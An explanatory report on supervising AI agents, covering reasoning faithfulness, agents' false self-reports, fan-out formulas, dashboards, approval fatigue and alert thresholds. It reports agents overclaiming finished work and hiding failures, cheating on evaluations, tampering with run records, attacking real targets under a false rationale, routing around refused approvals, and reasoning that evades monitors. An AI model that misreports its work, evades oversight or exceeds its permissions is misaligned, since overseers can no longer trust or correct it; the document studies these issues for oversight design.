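The tool calls and results in a log don't depend on the agent's account, but they can still mislead. A tool may report a success that never happened, as in the case AgentStepper exposed. OpenAI reported that agents running its GPT-6 Astra model had tried to alter the records of their own runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). An organisation that relies on a log should therefore keep it where the agent can't change it.

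Visible reasoning is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. This text can affect the action because the model draws on it as it generates what comes next. But much of the model's computation never appears in words, and some of the reasons it writes may have had no effect on what it did.

An agent states its plan before it does the work, so the plan matches what happens only if the agent follows it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents drop many of the steps they plan.

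An agent writes its summary after it acts, and nothing ensures that the summary matches the log. *HANSEL* gives the example of an agent that reports finding a product that meets every condition, when it had failed to apply the right filters and missed a product that qualified.

### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

Reasoning is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects what produced the action. Suppose the agent checking the shop's payment code writes, "Nobody uses the voucher code, so I'll skip it." The developer can easily follow that. But if the agent would have skipped the voucher code whether or not it thought anyone used it, the reasoning isn't faithful, even if it's true that nobody does.

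Researchers test faithfulness by changing something that should matter, then comparing what the model does with what it writes. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Both models are old, and the test may be too strict. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the steps a model writes even if the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

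The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a newer experiment on Anthropic's Mythos 5 after an incident in August 2026 in which agents went after real targets outside a security test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, which they repeatedly edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model attacked as often as before and justified this by concluding that the target was simulated.

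If that belief had driven the attacks, evidence against it should have made some difference. The model may have disbelieved the evidence, but it never made the opposite mistake of wrongly concluding that a target was real. It also agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. A supervisor who read only one of these justifications could easily have mistaken it for the real reason.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model acted (influence) from what steps it took (process). Reasoning can also show one of these well and the other badly. For example, the payment agent's text might accurately list the calculations that led it to a refund error but not show why it looked at refunds first.

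Visible reasoning is still worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that automated checkers generally did better with the reasoning than with actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative. But Exame describes a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of rule-breaking by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the number of records or explained the result. The reasoning may have made the violations look acceptable. The flowchart study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests that people may be open to the same effect.

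### Models that need to write less

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's announcement, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

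In one test, AISI had models solve maths problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

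OpenAI measured the same ability on more than 13,000 tasks. When reasoning for about 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change what it wrote 60.9% of the time, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes in how OpenAI builds its models. They measured how well models reason without writing and how well models control what they write. Models reasoned better without writing if their base version was better at predicting text, and some changes to their architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text generated by other models could both increase control over what a model writes. Wang and colleagues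 conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are indirect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its working, and one that can edit its reasoning on request may never do so otherwise. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. The Russian business magazine Инк notes that, in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already distinguished models that need to write out their reasoning from models that only tend to. The new results are good evidence that the need is shrinking, but much weaker evidence about whether the tendency is changing.

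This makes an omission from an agent's reasoning weak evidence. If the payment agent's text never mentions a failed test, the developer can't conclude that the failure played no part in what it did next. An admission is much more useful. If the agent writes, "I can't open the last three files, so I'll guess what they do," she knows which part of its work to check.

Someone checking an agent's account of itself may not see its original reasoning, and a summary can leave out the one sentence they need. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omitted theirs by default.

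### Reports that leave out failures

Some agents report work they never did. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents under pressure, describes an email clean-up in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In a Spotify task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions the user wanted but abandoned the removals, then marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions.

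Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found that agents often make false reports even when nothing is broken and nobody pressures them. They asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, that were small enough for each model to take in at once. Their software counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it reached the agent. An AI judge then compared the agent's report with the count.

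In 1,140 runs with 12 models, agents left at least one file unopened 67.9% of the time. In 80.4% of those cases, the agent's report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. That share ranged from 59% to 96% across models.

Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and opened every file in only 366. Even if they claimed a complete review in all 366, fewer than half of such claims were true. Agents that made false claims missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

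Smyth and colleagues tested models older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but newer models' reports aren't necessarily more candid. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

In everyday use, the harm seems smaller. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes where an agent departed from what its developer wanted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that most of the episodes in that analysis wasted effort and reduced trust rather than causing damage.

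An agent can give a false account without intending to deceive. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. When the tool's response clearly stated that it had failed, they reported the failure honestly. Clearer error messages should prevent many false reports, though they wouldn't help with files that an agent never tried to open.

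An agent's confident tone does not help in spotting a false report. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), AI judges treated confident wording as evidence that an agent had finished its task. On one set of tasks, agents that explicitly declared themselves finished falsely claimed success in about three quarters of their failures.

Asking the agent is not much better. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI analysed how five models broke the rules of security tests, with 475 runs per model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, when questioned afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and that their reasoning often hadn't mentioned it. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

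### Checking a report against the log

Researchers at Oxford and SaferAI warn that people who read an agent's explanation alongside its code tend to accept the agent's view of what it did, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking such explanations against the raw action log.

To check an agent's account of its work, the developer splits it into separate claims and looks for the evidence behind each one. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) counts a tool call and its result together as one piece of evidence, which is sensible because the call alone shows only that the agent tried. As *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) points out, an agent whose test program crashed has no grounds for saying the tests pass.

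Suppose the payment agent's report makes four claims:

| Claim | What the log shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I read all 12 card-payment files." | Text from only 9 of the files reached the agent | False |
| "The tests pass." | The test program crashed before running any tests | Unsupported |
| "Refunds come out a cent short." | A trial refund of a $20.00 order returned $19.99 | Supported |
| "I skipped the voucher code because nobody uses it." | The agent never opened the voucher code or searched for anything that uses it | It did skip the code; the reason is unknown |

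A simple program could check the first claim by counting files. The last claim is harder to check because a log shows what the agent did but not why. This log shows that the agent didn't look for evidence that the voucher code was out of use, but not what made it skip that code. The developer could rerun the agent on a copy of the shop where other code clearly uses vouchers, and see whether it still skips the voucher code. She would need several runs because agents don't behave the same way every time.

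Checking the claims in a report also can't reveal what the report leaves out. The gift-card agent's report would pass, although it never mentioned the stand-in database. *AgentDecept* makes a similar point about the Spotify task, where the missing removals become obvious only when someone compares the report with the original request. The developer therefore also needs to list what she asked for and which steps failed, then look for each item in the report.

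An organisation can also test an agent's honesty in advance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking it to summarise a file that someone has deliberately deleted, to see whether it admits it can't.

### When a robot explains itself

A humanoid whose control software includes a language model could tell the warehouse worker, "I put the bin down because it was slipping." This explanation could be unfaithful for the same reasons as a software agent's, and it might be even further from the real cause. If the language model chooses the next task while a separate, faster controller moves the joints, the controller determines how hard to grip and when to step back. The language model may have to infer the reason for a movement from the camera image, much as the worker would from watching.

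Physical measurements can settle some of the robot's claims. Force sensors in the hands could show whether the bin was slipping, and a scale under the conveyor could confirm that the bin arrived. But sensors can be wrong, and the worker has no time to check a claim about grip while a bin is falling. The robot's explanations are probably more useful afterwards, to someone working out why a lift failed.

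AISI, OpenAI, and Smyth and colleagues all tested software, so their error rates can't be applied to robots. The RoboLeader experiments gave people reasons for a robotic convoy's route, but tested how those reasons affected people's choices, not whether a robot's own explanation was faithful.

Researchers could adapt the hint test for a humanoid. If the robot says it used two hands because the bin was heavy, they could give it an empty bin that looks the same. If it still uses two hands and still gives weight as the reason, the worker shouldn't rely on its explanation.

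## Following many agents at once

While the developer checks one agent's report against its log, her other agents keep working or wait for an answer. Fan-out is researchers' term for the number of agents or robots that one person can keep usefully busy. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed estimating it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably well without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again, including the time spent understanding the problem and deciding what to do.

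### Deriving fan-out

Suppose each of the developer's agents works well for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of her attention. A full cycle lasts 15 minutes and uses 3 minutes of her time, so she could look after five agents in turn. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

= neglect time / interaction time + 1

The "+ 1" is the agent she is dealing with while the other four run. Olsen and Goodrich used the first form, which divides by "interaction effort", because they couldn't tell exactly when a person was thinking about a robot. Later papers mostly use the second form, which uses interaction time.

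Now suppose she needs another 2 minutes at each visit to remember what the agent was doing and why. Each visit then takes 5 minutes, and fan-out falls to 12 / 5 + 1 = 3.4, so she can look after three agents rather than five. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining context probably limited fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots were.

Even 3.4 is optimistic, because it leaves her no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping her within that limit would lower the estimates from 5 to 3.5 and from 3.4 to 2.4.

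### Adding waiting time

Machines don't take turns to need help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes time when the supervisor is helping another machine and time before the supervisor notices that help is needed. If each agent waits 3 minutes on average, the developer's fan-out falls again, to 12 / (5 + 3) + 1 = 2.5.

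The formula is a little odd because it counts the time an agent spends waiting, even though a waiting agent takes none of the operator's time. She could start ten agents and let most of them queue. Cummings and Mitchell count the wait because the machine should have been getting attention during it, and they describe the result as a cautious upper limit rather than a prediction.

Waiting time also depends on the number of machines, which the formula is meant to calculate. Suppose the agents' running times average 12 minutes and the developer's visits average 3 minutes, both varying randomly according to the exponential distribution common in queueing theory. With three agents, each would wait about 1.4 minutes for her on average. With five, the average wait would be about 3.7 minutes, even if she noticed every request immediately.

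In practice, people often don't notice that an agent has a problem. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on bombing missions, with one of four kinds of computer support. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the drones' waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, far more than queues did. Including waiting time cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%. The cut was smallest for the most automated support, in which the computer armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

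Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The researchers also assumed that anyone who did nothing while a drone needed help had lost awareness, but that person could have noticed the problem and been thinking about it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't account for how much the supervisor understands. If an update lets the developer's agents run for 24 minutes instead of 12, and she still gives each one 3 minutes, her fan-out rises from 5 to 9. But in those 3 minutes, enough to read about 700 words, she now has to take in twice as much work from each agent. If she spent 6 minutes on each visit to keep up, her fan-out would go back to 5. If she approved everything after a 30-second glance, it would be 25 even with agents that run for only 12 minutes.

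There is some evidence that people understand less when robots run alone for longer. *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, a review by Wong and Seet, describes an experiment by Riley and Strater in which people supervised two robots. The participants were better at predicting what would happen next when they drove the robots themselves than when the robots had more autonomy.

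Neglect time also depends on what counts as working well. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that is quickly approaching its target but heading into a dead end. A coding agent that is steadily building the wrong feature would look productive in the same way.

Slowing a robot down also increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the point where it needs new instructions. At half speed, neglect time rises from 12 minutes to 24 and fan-out rises from 5 to 9, but the nine slow robots would do no more work than the five fast ones.

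### Experiments with teams of robots

Wong and Seet report that workload generally rises with the number of robots. Ruff and colleagues found this with up to four drones. Adams compared one, two and four robots carrying materials, and workload was significantly higher with four. Trouvain and Wolf compared two, four and eight robots inspecting an area and found that workload increased significantly at eight. When Squire and Parasuraman doubled the number of robots from four to eight, people reported a higher workload and poorer awareness.

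The results of these experiments point in the same direction, but they don't establish how many machines one person can safely supervise, because the tasks and the robots' abilities differed. Endsley has suggested that awareness is largely independent of workload until workload passes a critical level. If so, a supervisor could add several machines with little trouble and then lose track after adding one more.

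Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether fan-out formulas could find that limit. Twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze in eight minutes. When a robot reached an object, the person had to find a city on a map before the robot could pick the object up. This task stood in for identifying something on video. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze when time ran out.

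People did best with four to six robots. Teams of six and eight robots collected only about three more objects than teams of two, though some of those objects were deeper in the maze. The larger teams also lost more robots than the smaller ones. With more robots to choose from, people got worse at picking the one that most needed help.

None of the four prediction methods reliably gave the right answer:

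| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average number of robots active | Rose with the number of robots in the session |
| Neglect time / interaction time + 1 | Also rose with the number of robots |
| The same formula with waiting time | Fairly consistent, but too low |
| Performance with and without attention | Three robots from most sessions, five from one |

The method in the first row comes from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, and the one in the last row comes from *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* by Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005).

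The basic formula failed because neglect time changed with the number of robots a person controlled. People with two robots kept changing the robots' routes, which shortened the time the robots spent alone. People with eight were too busy to interfere and also sent robots deeper into the maze, so neglect times were much longer. A company therefore can't time a developer with two agents and use the formula to predict whether she can handle eight. It would have to watch her work with different numbers of agents and see where the results stop improving.

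### How developers follow several coding agents

The best recent evidence on software agents comes from Long and colleagues, who built and tested a tool called ParallelPilot. They first interviewed 14 developers in a Microsoft research organisation, half of them PhD interns. On average, these developers spent 45% of their coding time running several agents at once and 49% working with a single agent. The developers usually started another agent because they were waiting for the first.

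All 14 said that following several agents took extra work. One couldn't remember what they had told the agent in another window, and others came back to find that an agent had been stuck on a question. Long and colleagues identified five practices that developers used to cope, and named them PILOT after their initials:

- Planning: the developer splits the work into tasks, picks one to follow closely, and gives each agent the files and instructions it needs.
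- Isolating: agents work on separate parts of the code. One developer found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.
- Logging: the developer keeps notes of what each agent has tried and decided. Seven of the 14 kept files for this.
- Observing: the developer arranges the screen so that every agent is easy to check. Ten could see all their active agents at a glance.
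- Triaging: the developer decides which agent needs attention now, because it has finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unusually long.

The developers were especially likely to miss questions and errors, although these needed an immediate response.

ParallelPilot supports these practices with three components that run alongside the developer's usual tools. A planning screen uses an AI model to find tasks that would change the same file or that need another task's result. It then suggests which agent should do what and in which order, and the developer can change this plan. A run-logger saves each session as a full record, a shorter history and a one-line summary. A dashboard shows what each agent has done, is doing and will do next, and makes an agent's card blink if the agent asks a question, hits an error or goes quiet for too long.

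### Testing ParallelPilot

Sixteen developers from the same company, nearly all fairly new to running several agents, tried ParallelPilot. Each worked on two small apps for 20 minutes, one with the tool and one with only GitHub's Copilot coding assistant. Each app had six tickets, or requests for changes. Long and colleagues varied which app and which setup came first.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
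|---|---:|---:|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The figures are averages, and the last four rows are the developers' own ratings. Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot and ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. Fourteen of the 16 preferred it to their current setup. The small increases in control, successful redirection and trust were not statistically significant, though a study with so few people could have missed a modest improvement. When asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four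 chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary setup.

The follow-up interviews suggest why control didn't improve much. The dashboard could show that an agent had stopped, but a developer still had to understand the code to know what to tell it. Some developers had also kept their memory fresh by working out each agent's progress themselves, which the dashboard now did for them. One described this as "giving up my internal representation", an effect that passive processing could explain.

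The gain in speed may come more from planning than from the dashboard. Developers who reported the biggest improvements in coordination also tended to show the biggest gains in tickets completed, whereas improvements in monitoring correlated only with feeling more efficient. These correlations are exploratory and come from 16 people who all used the complete tool, so the study can't separate the effects of the tool's parts.

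The researchers checked that completed tickets had produced real code changes, but developers didn't have to review the code or combine the agents' changes. The 63% gain is therefore in producing changes, and careful review could offset some of it. Twenty minutes is also too short to show how well someone resumes work after lunch, when a saved history might help more.

### Designing a shared dashboard

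Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who may have seven agent terminals open at once. Terminals show each agent's text but not its progress or how its work affects the other agents. Adomaitis suggests learning from strategy games, which let players see the whole map and zoom in where they need to act.

The developer's dashboard might look like this:

| Agent | Status | Agents losing time | Attention needed | Help next |
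|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bug fix | Says it has finished | 1 | 5 min | 3rd |
| Gift cards | Asks whether cards expire; the test agent is waiting for its code | 2 | 1 min | 1st |
| Payment check | Same command has failed three times | 1 | 2 min | 2nd |
| Tests | Waiting for gift cards | – | None | – |

Each agent keeps the same row, so the developer learns where to look. If the rows moved whenever priorities changed, she would have to find every agent again. A robot display can also help people keep their bearings when they switch between robots. Wong and Seet describe one by Calhoun and colleagues that zoomed out from one drone and then in on the next. This improved people's sense of where the drones were and helped them find the right view faster.

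Agents that are working normally need only an unobtrusive label. The display should highlight exceptions, such as a question or a repeated failure. An agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing may not be highlighted, so the developer still needs to check some agents that seem fine.

Olsen and Goodrich compared three ways to choose which machine to help next. A display can show each machine in turn, like a guard's security cameras, which takes no effort but may show the urgent one too late. It can show them all and let the person choose, which takes longer as the number grows. Or it can rank them by need, but this works only if it measures need well. For example, a robot with a broken wheel could stay at the top of the list forever because it never makes progress.

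One reasonable way to rank the jobs is to divide the loss from each minute of delay by the minutes of attention needed. In the table, the gift-card question comes first because one minute of the developer's time gets two agents moving. Taking the three jobs in the suggested order loses 13 minutes of agent time in total, compared with 25 if she works down the rows. But delay can do other harm, so if the payment agent were about to delete live customer records, it should come first regardless of the calculation.

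The ranking should also put current problems above predicted ones. Cummings and Mitchell tested one version of the display that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. People became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that already needed help.

Dependencies belong on the dashboard because a delay in one task can hold up others. Without the note about the test agent, the gift-card question would seem to affect only one agent. ParallelPilot also distinguishes tasks that need another task's result from tasks that only edit the same file, which the developer can do in either order but not at the same time.

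Finally, each status should link directly to its evidence. ParallelPilot links each card to the agent's terminal and history, and when an agent reports that it has finished, the dashboard prompts the developer to check before it marks the task as done. The weak results for control suggest that opening a terminal isn't enough. Linking the "says it has finished" status to a side-by-side view of the changed lines and test results would probably help more, though nobody has tested this.

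### Fleets of humanoids

The robot experiments described here used drones and mobile robots, often in simulation, so they are only a rough guide to humanoids. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a survey of research on connected humanoids, expect that a single factory may operate hundreds of them. By the basic formula, a supervisor who needs 3 minutes for each problem could look after 100 robots only if each one worked well alone for nearly five hours (297 minutes) at a time.

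Waiting is riskier for a humanoid than for a software agent, because a robot that stops in an aisle may fall or block other robots and people. Nguyen and colleagues point out that balance needs fast control on the robot and can't depend on a network connection, let alone a busy supervisor. The robot should therefore be able to put down its load and wait safely without help. The supervisor's dashboard needs a map as well as a fixed row for each robot, since a robot's position affects how urgently it needs attention.

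All the fan-out formulas treat the machines as independent, but connected robots can fail together. Nguyen and colleagues warn that unsafe learned behaviour could spread through a fleet. If a faulty update stopped all 100 robots at once and the supervisor had to deal with them one by one, the last would wait nearly five hours.

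## Approval requests, alerts and review work

Many of the interruptions on the developer's dashboard are approval requests, which hold an agent's action until a person allows or refuses it. They work only if she reads them, and she has little reason to read most of them.

### One request, from trigger to decision

A developer tells a coding agent to "clean up the old branches". A branch is a separate line of changes to the code, and teams tend not to delete finished ones. The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, picks three whose names look old and prepares a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar real incident.

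Her settings determine whether the command triggers a request. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the product's original default, under which every file change and shell command needs a person's approval. She sees something like this:

```
git push origin --delete login-fix spring-sale refunds-old
[Allow once]   [Always allow]   [Refuse]
```

She can read the command in a few seconds, but checking it takes longer. She needs to know that "origin" is the shared server, not her laptop, whether a colleague has unfinished work in `refunds-old`, and whether anyone else has a copy, and the request includes none of this. She also has to remember what she asked for, since "clean up" could have meant only the copies on her laptop.

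If she refuses, the agent receives her refusal and usually looks for another way to finish the job. That helps when a safer way exists. But one developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several of Codex's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another method. The developer couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. In this example, the agent would need to know whether she meant "don't delete these three" or "don't delete anything on the shared server".

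If a supervisor doesn't answer an approval request, the agent waits, and so does any other agent that needs its work. A humanoid holding a bin can't always wait, so its requests need a safe default action for when no one answers, such as putting the bin down.

The labels on permission settings can also mislead people. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". A supervisor who expects a request before every action may assume that the agent has done nothing when no request arrives. Michael and Roesner also found no way in the app for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, to permanently withdraw access to a folder. Either product may have changed since.

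### How people learn to approve

The work continues as soon as the developer approves a request, but checking it first takes a few minutes and usually turns up nothing wrong. After enough of these checks, she may start clicking "allow" without reading. This is called approval fatigue, and a supervisor with several agents develops it sooner.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Careful users would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of requests for single actions, which more strongly suggests that they pay less attention to single actions. But rejecting a plan may often just mean asking for a change, so the gap doesn't measure only attention.

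Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. Auto mode, the automatic check that now replaces most requests, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

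Fatigue explains only part of this result, since testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even at the start of the session. They may already have been in the habit of approving requests, or may not have recognised the danger. They also had little to lose because none of the code was theirs, and developers probably protect their own projects better. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to make the default.

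Many users have cut down on approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off approval checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of command-line users had written a rule that automatically allows some commands. These rules often covered any Python program, which can do almost anything.

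Developers say they are more careful than this. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought that checking defeated the purpose if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

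About 77% of the volunteers said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they didn't expect. While 98% were more willing to let an agent read than do other things, 62% would never give one access to sensitive data. Because these answers are self-reported, they are better evidence of what people consider risky than of how often they notice it.

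Some tools learn from past approvals and stop asking about similar actions. Based on the interviews, Salerno and colleagues warn that if people approved an action because they were tired or had a deadline, such a tool would permanently allow similar actions without asking.

### How developers supervise without requests

Approving single actions is a small part of how developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four forms of supervision, two of which take place before the agent starts work.

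Some developers spent a lot of time setting controls in advance, for example by listing files the agent must never delete or writing standing instructions about the project. Others left the default settings alone. Developers also planned with the agent. They split a job into small pieces, argued with the agent about the design and sometimes wrote the hardest few lines themselves. One had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large task, because it would make a technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

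The third form was watching the agent work, which the developers rarely did. When they noticed an agent going wrong, some found it easier to stop it and start again with a better request than to correct it partway through.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. They found agents' code harder to review than their own because they hadn't thought it through by writing it themselves. Each correction also made more work, because the agent might change other parts of the code while fixing the fault, so the developer had to read everything again.

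To keep up, the developers took shortcuts such as trusting plans and passed tests, and skimming the output for anything odd. They also relied on agents most for the work they were least familiar with. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, because every line "looked legit". Another gave two different agents the same task and trusted the result more if the agents agreed.

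Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that so little monitoring was enough because the tasks were small. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, so the same shortcuts would now leave more work unchecked.

### Setting the threshold for an alert

Any system that decides when to interrupt a person can raise a false alarm about something harmless or miss something dangerous. Making the system more sensitive reduces misses but adds false alarms.

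Auto mode shows the trade-off in figures. A fast first filter errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

| Result | First filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
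| Real oversteps missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous oversteps, the first filter alone would raise about 850 false alarms and miss fewer than one of the 10 on average. Both stages together would raise about 40 false alarms and miss about two oversteps. The 17% miss rate for the two stages comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

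In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't mislead it.

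The right threshold for a request to a person depends on that person too. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *s* the share of harmful actions the person catches when asked, and *c* the cost of interrupting them. Leaving aside good actions that the person wrongly refuses, a request is worthwhile if:

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an interruption takes one minute of the developer's time and a bad deletion takes ten hours to repair. If she caught every bad deletion, a request would save time on average whenever the chance of harm was above 1 in 600. If she caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, the chance would have to exceed about 1 in 82. An inattentive supervisor should therefore get fewer requests. And because *s* falls as the number of requests grows, each needless request makes the useful ones less effective.

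### Rules from industrial alarm management

Operators of refineries and power stations had this problem long before AI agents. The American standard ISA-18.2, which builds on the British guide EEMUA 191, reserves the word "alarm" for an abnormal condition that needs a timely response from the operator. Anything else belongs in a log or on an ordinary display.

The standard also gives numerical targets. An average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator, or 150 a day, is very likely to be acceptable, and about two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time. Roughly 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

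A request every ten seconds is 60 in ten minutes, or six times the threshold for an alarm flood. The comparison is loose, because a plant alarm usually signals a fault while most approval requests concern normal work, and an agent, unlike a chemical reaction, stops until someone answers. Teams can still count their requests against the targets, although these are rules of thumb from control rooms and nobody has established equivalents for software agents or humanoids.

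Alarm engineers set an alarm's priority by how bad the consequence would be and how much time the operator has to prevent it. On a developer's dashboard, an agent's request to delete branches can have low priority, since nothing is deleted until the developer answers. A running job that will email 4,000 customers in six minutes should go to the top, with the time left displayed.

An alert also has to arrive early enough for someone to act on it. The warehouse worker can respond to "battery flat in 20 minutes", but not to "bin slipping" if the bin will hit the floor in half a second. The robot's own controller has to handle the slip and report it afterwards.

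Grouping alerts and requests reduces their number further. If the test database fails and four agents stop, the developer needs one alert that names the database and lists the agents. Grouping is risky when the items only look alike. A single request to delete 14 branches might cover 13 abandoned ones and one with unfinished work that a colleague changed yesterday, so the display should highlight that branch.

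### Which remedies have evidence behind them

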